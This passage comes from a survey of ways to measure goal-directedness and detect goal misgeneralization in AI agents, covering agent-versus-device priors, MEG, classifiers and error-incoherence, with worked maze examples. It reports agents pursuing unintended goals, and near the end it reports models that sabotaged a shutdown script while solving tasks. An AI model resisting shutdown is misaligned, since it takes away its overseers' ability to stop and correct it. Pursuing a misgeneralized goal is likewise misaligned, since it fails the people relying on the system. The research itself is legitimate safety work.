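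| 4 | 1/84 | 1/1,771 | 95% |
| 400 | 1/8,400 | 1/1,771 | 17% |

The mouse did the same thing in both rows, but lengthening the list of goals reversed the verdict. For a corridor of T steps and a list of N equally weighted goals, the odds in favour of "agent" are

$$\frac{(T+2)(T+3)}{6N}$$

With 400 goals, the verdict switches back to "agent" once the corridor is at least 47 steps long, although a longer corridor provides no new evidence about why the mouse goes right.

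This problem arises for a real agent in CoinRun. The agent is the best-known case of goal misgeneralization, but it might count as a device under some priors because "run right, and jump when something is in the way" is a fairly short rule. Langosco and colleagues computed the mixtures only for the gridworld, so nobody knows how the CoinRun agent would be classified.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A broken mouse might drift along a winding passage and never turn back. "Keep following the passage" is a mechanical rule, but a rule based only on the cell in front can't determine which way the passage bends, so the device mixture will predict the turns badly. The agent mixture will predict the run well, because the end of the passage is on the list of goals and every step brings the mouse closer to it. A search using this score could fill its archive with winding dead ends where almost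 any moving mouse looks purposeful.

### Choosing the priors

The initial 50:50 split is the prior that matters least, and the contents of the two lists matter more. If a tester thought that only 1 mouse in 1,000 was goal-directed, the evidence for the misgeneralizing policy would drop by 6.9 points, from 15.9 to 9, and the verdict would stay the same.

Orseau and colleagues show this with a triangle that heads for one balloon but turns towards another before reaching it. If the list contains only fixed goals, "device" wins by about 28 points. If it also allows the goal to change during a run, "agent" wins by about 34. Langosco and colleagues did not allow the goal to change, so their version might misjudge a mouse that visits the corner and then the cheese.

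A list of possible goals can also be too broad. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every deterministic policy is the single best policy for some combination of goal and beliefs about the environment. For instance, the system might believe that any departure from what it actually does would permanently ruin its chances. They point out that this is a challenge for Orseau and colleagues' approach, since being optimal for some goal doesn't mark out a special class of systems. They also regard the goal-seeking and mechanical descriptions as different ways of explaining the same behaviour, whereas the calculation requires them to be competing hypotheses.

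The usual way to guard against contrived goal-seeking explanations is to give complicated goals less weight. A goal that spells out every move is at least as long as the mechanical rule it replaces, so it is no simpler as an explanation. McGregor and colleagues concede that contrived explanations are rarely useful and that their framework cannot yet rank explanations.

Weighting rules by simplicity also causes problems. Orseau and colleagues consider halving a rule's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. But a program can contain a planner and a goal, so anything that counts as an agent can also count as a device if its program is longer by a fixed number of bits. The evidence for "agent" then stops growing at roughly that number of bits, however long the run. If slow programs also lose weight, rules that have to plan are penalized heavily, and Orseau and colleagues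 warn that everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest penalizing the length of goals twice as heavily, an adjustment the theory doesn't require.

Others conclude that no choice of priors is the correct one. Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) say in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such measures show how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They also ask how anyone could distinguish a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a slightly more detailed version of it, such as winning the match within a certain time. This question doesn't arise in the gridworld because the researchers decided in advance that goals are squares.

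Imperfect priors are less of a problem for a search than for a theory of agency, because a search only needs to rank levels, and it can still do that if the priors treat all levels alike. But when every square is a possible goal, a larger maze has more possible goals and each gets less prior weight, so even the ranking depends partly on the size of the maze.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal workings are consistent with holding beliefs about its surroundings and acting optimally on them. This requires neither comparing predictions nor a prior over devices. But a yes-or-no check gives a search little guidance, and a mouse that made small mistakes would presumably fail it.

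### Beyond small grids

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. The computation is manageable in a 20 × 20 maze, because a program can find the shortest routes to all 400 or so squares almost instantly. If a goal can be any two squares visited in order, there are 159,600 possible goals. CoinRun is harder, because each goal would need its own solution to a game full of moving enemies. Langosco and colleagues also mention the alternative of training a new agent on every possible reward function and seeing which trajectories result, but they say this is intractable in practice.

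They also admit that the framework doesn't naturally fit systems of several agents. Yet one of the clearest known cases of goal misgeneralization is the sphere-visiting agent that followed its partner into penalties. Its apparent goal was to follow a moving companion, not to reach a fixed place.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replace the sums with a trained classifier. They generate some policies by inventing random reward functions and solving for the best behaviour, and others by choosing actions at random. The classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart. If it gives a policy π a probability c of being the optimized kind, the policy's goal-directedness is

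$$G(\pi) = \frac{c}{1-c}$$

This comparison works like the previous one, but uses random policies instead of the device mixture. Once trained, the classifier can score a policy without solving for every goal again. In small artificial environments with 10 states and 4 actions, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever. Optimized policies did this less often than random ones, so the clue could help a search detect a stuck mouse.

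The method worked less well in environments with less structure, where the best policies for random rewards were spread almost as evenly as random policies. Rajcic and Søgaard tried a related idea, training up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, but a classifier given only the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. Their result provides little evidence about classifiers that use behaviour, which are the kind a search would use.

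Random policies are also a weak comparison for goal-seeking ones. A wall-following mouse is far from random, so a classifier trained only on random and optimized policies may well classify it as optimized, even though Orseau and colleagues easily recognized similar behaviour with their device mixture.

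## Measuring goal-directedness by maximum entropy

MacDermott and colleagues also compare goal-seeking with random behaviour, but they calculate what each predicts instead of training a classifier on examples. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming all actions are equally likely. One version also searches for the goal, so users don't have to specify it.

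### From a goal to a prediction

A utility function U represents the goal by giving each outcome a number, much as a reward function does. This is not enough to predict a clumsy agent, which could fall short of the best outcome in many different ways. MacDermott and colleagues assume as little as possible about how it falls short, and for this they use entropy, a measure of randomness. The entropy of a single choice, where action a has probability p(a), is

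$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

A decision's entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely, at about 0.69 for two actions and 1.39 for four. These values are in nats because the logarithm is natural. A policy's entropy is the sum of its decisions' entropies, each averaged over what the agent might observe at that decision.

The calculation has four steps:

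1. Pick a utility function.
2. For each average utility that some policy could attain, find the most random policy that attains it.
3. From this set of policies, choose the one that best predicts the agent's actions, meaning the one that gives them the highest average log-probability.
4. Subtract the average log-probability that a uniform guess would give them.

In symbols, with $\Pi_U$ for the set of policies from step 2 and |A| for the number of actions available,

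$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

For a single decision, the policies in step 2 all have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a', s]}}$$

The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy is uniform. As β grows, the policy chooses the best action more reliably, and when β is negative it gives worse actions higher probability.

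MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a grid. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the mouse can tell which, and it makes one move. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The maximum entropy model puts these odds at $e^{2\beta}$, so the best fit is β = ln 2. The model's average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with ln 0.5, or about −0.69, for a uniform guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the limit as β goes to infinity.

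In a maze the mouse makes many moves, and the value of each depends on the later ones. The same formula for $\pi_\beta$ still works if a quantity called the soft Q-function replaces the expected utility. A computer calculates it backwards from the last step:

$$Q_t(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(a' \mid s')}\right]$$

The second term is roughly what the next state s′ is worth to an agent that will keep acting with the same imperfect skill. To find the best β, the algorithm raises β when the agent's average utility is higher than the model's and lowers it when the agent's is lower. Prediction accuracy has a single peak in β, so this procedure doesn't get stuck at a worse local maximum.

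### Properties of the score

Utility has no natural unit, so doubling every utility shouldn't change a measure of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues prove that theirs doesn't change when every utility is multiplied by the same nonzero number or increased by the same amount, because β adjusts to compensate. If β were fixed at 1, a mouse that always gets the cheese would have an average log-probability of −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, so it would seem more goal-directed just because the utilities were larger.

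They also prove that the score is never negative and never exceeds the sum of ln |A| over all decisions. Uniformly random behaviour scores zero. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the unique best or unique worst policy for the utility function.

If the agent's decisions cannot affect the utility, the score is zero. When the cheese is walled off, for example, every mouse scores zero for seeking it. Rajcic and Søgaard object that in a maze without cheese every strategy is optimal, so wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They acknowledge that the score there is zero, but point out that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get. In another example, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and argue that the result depends on how the situation is modelled. But if every policy has the same average utility, the only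 policy in step 2 is the uniform one, and the score is again zero. Whatever this means for a theory of agency, a score of zero is useful in a search because it gives no credit to levels where the mouse's actions make no difference.

Once the goal is fixed, the score depends on the agent's behaviour only through its average utility. Adding up the logarithms of the model's probabilities over a run gives

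$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)\right] = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - c(\beta)$$

where c depends on β and the level but not on the agent. Suppose a mouse always gets cheese on the left but gets cheese on the right only 60% of the time. It gets the cheese in 80% of runs overall, so it also scores 0.19, although its mistakes show a leaning to the left. Everitt and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier measures, including this one, which is partly Everitt's own work. They say that such measures often equate goal-directedness with performance and ignore differences in capability.

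The formula becomes simpler still for a yes-or-no goal in a maze where each move has a certain result. If the agent achieves the goal in a share q of runs, and a mouse moving at random achieves it in a share b, then

$$\mathrm{MEG} = q \ln \frac{q}{b} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-b}$$

With q = 0.8 and b = 0.5, this gives 0.19 again. The next table applies it to the three invented mice, with the corner as the goal and b = 0.05.

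| Agent (invented) | Regret | Corner first | MEG for the corner | Regret × MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, seeks the cheese | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| B, seeks the corner | 0.95 | 0.94 | 2.59 | 2.46 |
| C, lost | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

This separates B from C much as multiplying regret by success above a baseline does, but here the level itself supplies the baseline.

### Searching over goals

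MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to influence users' preferences in an unknown direction. For such cases they define the score as the highest MEG for any utility function in some class. One way to choose the class is to name target variables, such as the mouse's position, and allow every utility function that depends only on them. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, and since rescaling makes no difference, there are effectively three utility functions: cheese is better, no cheese is better, or the two are equally good.

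There are far too many utility functions over positions to try one by one. The algorithm represents the utility function as a neural network and adjusts it together with β:

1. Start with an arbitrary network and an arbitrary β.
2. Calculate how an agent with this utility function and this β would act.
3. Adjust β by comparing average utilities, as before.
4. Adjust the network so that it gives more utility to states the real agent visits more often than the model does, and less to states the model visits more often.
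5. Repeat from step 2.

The procedure can settle on a utility function that no small change improves, even though a very different one would predict better. The result is therefore only a lower bound on the true score. For a search, an underestimate is safer than an overestimate, which would lead it to levels where nothing interesting happened. But an underestimate can also make the search miss good levels, as the underestimated regret did in Keys and Chests.

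The fitted utility function is a hypothesis about what the agent pursues, which a score alone doesn't provide. If the function gives high utility to the top left corner, an investigator has a candidate goal to test. But that candidate may be a step towards the final goal instead of the goal itself. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the agent's decisions affect some later outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the agent's measured goal-directedness towards those variables is at least as high as towards the outcome. They present this as an advantage, because investigators don't have to look arbitrarily far into the future for evidence. It also means that a high score can't show whether the agent values the intermediate variables for themselves.

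### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. It gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else, and with probability 0.3 the wind pushes it one extra square up. In one experiment, they used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four. In the other, they made a policy choose a random action with probability ε, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives some of their results in nats.

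| Policy | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random action 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random action 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random action 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.091 |

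Both scores fall towards zero as the actions become more random. As the goal gets easier, the score for the environment's reward generally falls, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit, though it rises slightly between three goal squares and four. The score for the best goal found stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the real reward does.

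The first row illustrates the lower bound. If the network can represent the environment's reward, the best goal must score at least as high as that reward, yet the algorithm found only 34.3 nats when 37.8 were available. The 34.3 is an average over several starting networks and was the least stable of the four results, with a reported spread of 2.6.

In the fifth row, a policy that acts at random only 10% of the time seems highly goal-directed towards something, at 26.1 nats, but hardly at all towards the reward it was built to pursue. This is probably because the score for a known goal depends only on average return. Falling off the cliff carries a large penalty, so a few random moves can lower the return to what a much more random policy would get. The neural network, however, can leave out the cliff penalty and fit the agent's usual route.

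This result rules out using the difference in score between the best goal found and the intended goal as a fitness function, because a large difference does not show that the agent is pursuing something else. In CliffWorld, the difference is 23.7 nats for a policy that pursues the intended reward but sometimes slips, and 16.5 nats for a policy that is optimal for a four-square goal. Multiplying by regret would remove the second case, since an optimal policy has no regret, but not the first.

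### MEG as a fitness function

A mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always gets it, and in the one-move example both score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept the equal scores because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the agent's performance, good or bad, was an accident. They suggest changing the sign of the score whenever the agent does worse than random if someone prefers avoidance to count as negative.

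In levels where success is easy, the unsigned score can be higher for failure than for success. Suppose a random mouse reaches the corner 70% of the time. A mouse that always reaches it scores ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, while one that never does scores ln(1/0.3), or 1.20. The second mouse may be skilfully avoiding the corner, or it may be stuck against a wall. A search for levels where mice pursue the corner should therefore use the signed score. When the cheese is the goal being scored, a strongly negative score might still be worth investigating, because a mouse that skilfully avoids the cheese would be a striking case of competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

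A bigger problem is that the score, like the evidence for "agent", tends to grow with the length of the run. With four available actions, the maximum score is 13.9 nats over 10 steps and 69.3 nats over 50.

Dividing by the maximum removes most of the advantage of length but gives narrow mazes an advantage. If the corner is 20 steps away and only one route gets there in time, a mouse that takes it scores the full 27.7 nats. In an open grid where the corner is 10 squares up and 10 to the left, there are 184,756 shortest routes, and a mouse that always arrives at step 20 scores 15.6, or 56% of the maximum, even though its destination is just as clear. When the algorithm may choose the utility function, an open-grid mouse that always takes the same route could score higher, because a goal that also rewards the squares along that route would fit better, as the narrower goal did in CliffWorld.

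Stuck agents are the worst case for a search that uses the best goal found. Suppose a mouse spends 50 steps pushing against the wall beside its starting square, and every other direction is open. A utility function that rewards being in that square predicts every move, because pushing at the wall is the only way to stay. The mouse gets the maximum score of 69.3 nats, more than twice mouse B's score for walking 20 steps along the only route to the corner. If two of the four directions are blocked and the mouse pushes at either wall, the score is still 34.7 nats. Multiplying by regret doesn't help, because the stuck mouse never gets the cheese, so its regret is high.

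The cause is again that MEG compares the mouse with random behaviour, which is a weak comparison. MEG has no counterpart to the device mixture, which includes rules such as "keep pushing left". Starting the mouse in several squares and fitting one utility function to all the runs partly fixes this. If the mouse gets stuck wherever it starts, the utility function would have to favour a different square in each run, so no single function would predict the mouse's behaviour well.

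### Variables, environments and computing time

The score also depends on which target variables the investigator chooses. If these include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the investigator leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score can be misleadingly low. A mouse that seeks the corner would look aimless if the investigator recorded only whether it got the cheese. For agents that take instructions, the target variables have to include the instruction, because what counts as success depends on it.

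*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, responds to doubts about whether such measures are objective. It points out that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit, because the result is relative to a stated set of candidate objectives. That seems enough for a search, as long as the target variables stay the same from level to level.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and working this out for both becomes intractable as the number of decisions grows. The problem is easier when only one agent is being tested. For example, the sphere-visiting agent's partner was a bot, and a tester can treat a bot with a fixed policy as part of the environment.

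Another limit is that MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations the agent meets. Two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores if their first steps lead them to different regions. They suggest that changing the environment and checking which goals still predict the behaviour might separate true goals from ones that merely coincide with them, but they leave this to future work.

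The method can't work from recordings alone, because the algorithm has to try out other policies in the environment. A search already has a simulator for this, but computing time may be an obstacle. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, using a grid of only 40 squares, and they warn that the calculation may well be intractable in much larger environments. A search would also have to refit β and the neural network for each level it tried.

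### Learning the score from sampled policies

Xu and Rivera tried to keep contrived goals out of their classifier's training examples by using sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few states. A policy that is nearly optimal for a sparse reward may have to work towards something many steps away. They therefore distinguish random policies, policies optimized for a reward in every state, and policies optimized for a sparse reward. A classifier can learn to tell any two of these kinds apart.

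In their small artificial environments, the classifier's features were not enough to tell sparse rewards from dense ones. They then moved to Taxi, the grid-city game with 500 states and 6 actions. They trained 50 policies on rewards in every state and 50 on rewards in 1% of states, and fitted an ensemble of 40 neural networks to tell the two groups apart. The networks did this well on policies of the same kind.

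The networks did much worse on other policies. In one test, Xu and Rivera took trained taxi policies and changed 70 to 80 actions in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The networks rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. This is a serious failure, because a search needs above all to exclude that kind of breakdown. Xu and Rivera suggest, however, that the definition of incoherence behind the test may be poor. The networks also classified policies trained on the game's own reward, which is fairly sparse, as if they had been trained on dense rewards. Xu and Rivera's explanation is that a taxi can earn the large reward for a drop-off only once, while a policy trained on random sparse rewards can circle back and collect them repeatedly.

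Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. One version learned from every token (a word or piece of a word), and another from a single random token per text. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could still tell the two kinds of training apart when the models had learned from a different set of problems, with an accuracy above 70% for the version trained on every token. This shows that the type of training leaves a detectable trace, but not that the model trained on single tokens is pursuing a goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that outside toy examples they have no ground truth to check their classifiers against.

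Even a reliable classifier of this kind would give a search less information than MEG does. It could indicate that a mouse seems to be optimizing something, but it would not produce a utility function that identifies the corner as the mouse's goal.

### Attempts with larger agents

Later projects have measured larger agents by giving up part of what MEG attempts. Everitt and colleagues measure language models against their own abilities, but only for the goal stated in the prompt. They say it would also be valuable to measure directedness towards goals that come from training. One of their additional tests doesn't require measuring abilities. A model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, the tower collapses at a preset height, and the researchers check whether the model tries again. Except for the Gemini models, this test ranked the models much as the main score did. Persistence after a setback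 is useful evidence against a memorized routine, though a model caught in a loop might also keep stacking blocks.

Brown and Young come closest to fitting an unknown utility function to many agents. They give each object a score and suppose that an agent picks object A over object B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

This is the same form as the one-decision model of MacDermott and colleagues, with β absorbed into the scores. For each agent, 24 scores have to account for choices between 276 pairs of objects. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and their accuracy of about 90% is for the remaining quarter. MEG's algorithm fits and tests a utility function on the same behaviour, so a utility function that merely traces the agent's habits gets full credit. Holding back some levels for testing would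 be a simple improvement to MEG. However, Brown and Young's approach limits the possible goals to objects that the researchers placed in the maze, so it would not detect a mouse that seeks a corner.

MacDermott and colleagues hoped to extend their method to utility functions that depend on the agent's hidden states. Arghal and colleagues have since taken a different approach, training a small network to predict GPT-OSS-20B's next ten moves from its internal activity. Using activity recorded just after the model had finished reasoning, the best version identified the next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best result for identifying all of the first five moves was 7.3%, using activity recorded before the reasoning began, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Signs of a plan would help to distinguish an agent heading toward a goal from one that is stuck, but these signs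 are weak beyond the first few moves, and a list of moves doesn't show their purpose.

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a non-mathematical test that scores how far a system functions like an intentional actor, using five observable dimensions of behaviour. The test is meant to help decide how much oversight a system needs, and a general level of intention-like behaviour may be enough for that. A search for wrong goals also has to identify which goal the system is pursuing.

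*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey inviting mathematicians into the field, treats defining "goal" precisely enough for measurement as an open problem. In the meantime, it points to the time horizon, the highest task difficulty at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. Researchers can measure this for the largest models, but it only tracks success on tasks chosen in advance, which mouse B would simply fail.

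## Consistency across repeated runs and different levels

A search can run the same agent in the same level many times and compare how it fails as well as how often. An agent with a wrong goal should repeat the same error, while an incompetent agent's errors should be scattered. Mouse B ends up in the corner in 94 runs out of 100, while a lost mouse might end up in dozens of different squares. This suggests scoring agents by how consistent their errors are, which requires neither a list of goals nor a fitted utility function.

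### The same mistake every time

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, contrasts an AI that narrowly pursues the wrong goal with one whose behaviour, like much human behaviour, serves no consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made this contrast measurable. They treat consistent errors as a sign of a wrong goal and compare inconsistent errors to industrial accidents.

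Both halves of the argument have exceptions. Incompetence can be perfectly consistent. The stuck mouse that MEG overrated, here called E, pushes against the wall beside its starting square in every run. Its errors are more alike than B's, although it isn't heading anywhere. Similarly, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent.

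Goal-seekers can also behave differently from run to run. If two routes to the corner are equally short, B may take a different one each time. Recording only where the mouse finishes removes this variation, but a mouse that seeks dishes could still split its runs between two dishes at the same distance. Sometimes varying is even the best policy. A commenter on RobertM's post gives the example of games where a good player has to randomize, such as rock-paper-scissors.

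### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error on a question into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. In statistics, these terms usually describe the results of training a model several times. Here the model stays fixed, and the differences come from randomness in its answers and from changes to the examples that precede the question.

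The calculation is easiest to follow with squared distances, one of three versions that Hägele and colleagues tried. For a mouse, write each run as a list with a 1 for the outcome that occurred and a 0 for every other outcome. Call this list f, its average over runs $\bar{f}$, and the list for the right outcome y. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-f\rVert^2 = \lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar f-f\rVert^2$$

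The left side is the error, and the two terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over a set of questions:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a value near 1 means its errors rarely repeat. The table applies the formula to the invented mice, with the cheese as the right outcome.

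| Agent (invented) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, seeks the cheese | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.096 | 0.96 |
| B, seeks the corner | 1.90 | 1.79 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| C, lost, with all other endings recorded as "neither" | 1.90 | 1.70 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| C, lost, with each of those 89 endings in a different square | 1.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| E, stuck against a wall | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

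C looks almost as consistent as B when every way of getting lost counts as "neither". Recording the final square distinguishes them. But E has the lowest value, so a search for consistent errors would rank E, the stuck mouse, above B.

If the only recorded outcome is success or failure, the measure is redundant because it equals the success rate. A mouse that gets the cheese with probability p has an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. B and C each succeed 5% of the time, so both would score 0.05.

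### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, generally collecting at least 30 samples per question. On two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), they asked each question with ten different sets of example questions in front of it, one set at a time, and took three answers for each set. On SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real software, they ran each of 500 tasks 30 times and recorded which automatic checks the repaired code passed. They also asked safety questions, such as ones about being disconnected.

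The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned on average, or by how many actions it took. In every setting, errors were more scattered on the questions with longer reasoning. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers also compared samples within each question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

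*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers a different explanation for that second result. On many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning can justify only one or two answers, while a long chain can justify more. Answers would then vary more with longer reasoning because of the questions, whatever the model. The experiment doesn't rule this out.

Under either explanation, if failures scatter more in long tasks, a search that rewards consistency will favour short tasks. A corner-seeking mouse that occasionally slips may finish in the corner every time when it starts 5 steps away, but in several different places when it starts 80 steps away, even though its goal is the same. The scores based on predicting actions tended to favour long tasks instead, because they grew with the length of the run.

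The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less scattered on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. They started each network from 4,096 points and let it take 2,048 steps. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger, which the researchers interpret as learning the right target before learning to head for it reliably. The smaller networks eventually stopped following the program's path and stagnated, which lowered their variance. They are a real counterpart of mouse E, because their errors became more uniform when they reached the limit of their abilities. RobertM objects that this sort of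 bias comes from a lack of ability and isn't evidence of misalignment.

### What bias leaves out

Bias is the distance from a known right answer, so Hägele and colleagues could measure only variance on questions without one. For open-ended safety questions, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how widely the lists were spread. Answers could vary widely even on a multiple-choice safety question. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample when asked one about being disconnected.

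In a maze, a search can calculate bias because the intended goal determines the right answer. But a large bias shows only that the mouse keeps missing the cheese in a similar way. B and E both have large biases, so bias alone can't show that B is heading for the corner while E has no destination.

The answer treated as correct may itself be wrong. Hägele and colleagues therefore divide bias further, into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they expect it to dominate in very capable models trained on badly specified objectives. Neither part corresponds exactly to goal misgeneralization. The first also includes incompetence, since an agent in a new level can depart from its training objective because it seeks the corner or because it is stuck.

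### A ratio that rises with accuracy

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that error-incoherence can contradict the ordinary meaning of "incoherence". They made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original code, which used the log-probability version of the split. The last column below gives the squared-distance version for comparison.

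| Right answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Error-incoherence (logarithms) | Error-incoherence (squared distances) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

The models in the first two rows are equally consistent, since each gives its most common answer 8 times out of 9. Yet the one that is usually right gets the maximum incoherence score, higher even than the model that answers at random. Squared distances make the scores less extreme, but the usually correct model still scores highest.

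Graham and colleagues trace this to a simple approximation. Let $p_g$ be the share of samples that give the right answer and $p_m$ the share that give the model's most common answer. For single-letter answers, the logarithmic version is roughly

$$\text{Error-incoherence} \approx \frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}$$

When the most common answer is the right one, the two shares are equal and the ratio is 1, regardless of how often the model errs. When the model gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 and the right answer once, the ratio is (1/9)/(8/9), or 0.125.

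Summing the numerators and denominators over many questions can then make an improving model look worse. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to each of five questions and answers each of five others correctly 80% of the time. The numerators add up to 1 and the denominators to 6, so its error-incoherence is about 0.17. A larger model always gets the first five right and answers each of the others correctly 90% of the time. It departs from its usual answer half as often as the small model, but its error-incoherence is 1 because the denominator no longer includes any consistent errors.

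Graham and colleagues measured the same kind of data in four other ways:

- the entropy of the answers
- how often two samples disagree
- how often a sample differs from the most common answer
- how often a model misses a question it usually gets right

The experiments used the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and the hardest fifth of MMLU. All four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, while error-incoherence rose for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The same pattern appeared on GPQA.

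This is a serious objection to the claim that larger models are often less coherent, but a weaker one to the finding about reasoning length. Accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning. Lower accuracy by itself would tend to reduce the ratio, but the ratio rose. The comparison within each question held accuracy roughly constant. For the main results on the frontier models, the researchers also asked for a probability for each option instead of a single letter, so the approximation doesn't apply directly.

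Hägele and colleagues had responded to earlier criticism of their wording. In the discussion under RobertM's post, a member of the team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team also replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in the paper's abstract, and in their revised summary they describe its relationship to model intelligence as inconsistent. These changes came before the objection from Graham and colleagues and don't alter the formula, but they suggest a partial defence. If the ratio describes only the make-up of a model's errors, a score of 1.000 is correct for a model that rarely makes mistakes, because none of its error is systematic.

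A search would look for levels with low error-incoherence. By that standard, the ratio ranks the first two rows of the table sensibly, because the model that repeats a wrong answer is the one worth investigating. But a plain failure rate would rank them the same way, and neither number would show whether the repeated answer came from a wrong goal.

### Contradictions under resampling

Graham and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't require a right answer. It looks for sets of answers to the same question that no single agent could sincerely give. Before treating such a conflict as incoherence, they try to rule out two innocent causes.

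One reason samples can differ is that the question is ambiguous and the model interprets it differently each time. In one cited experiment, models were asked to solve problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down, and they often sabotaged the shutdown script. Other researchers later found that the sabotage largely stopped once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

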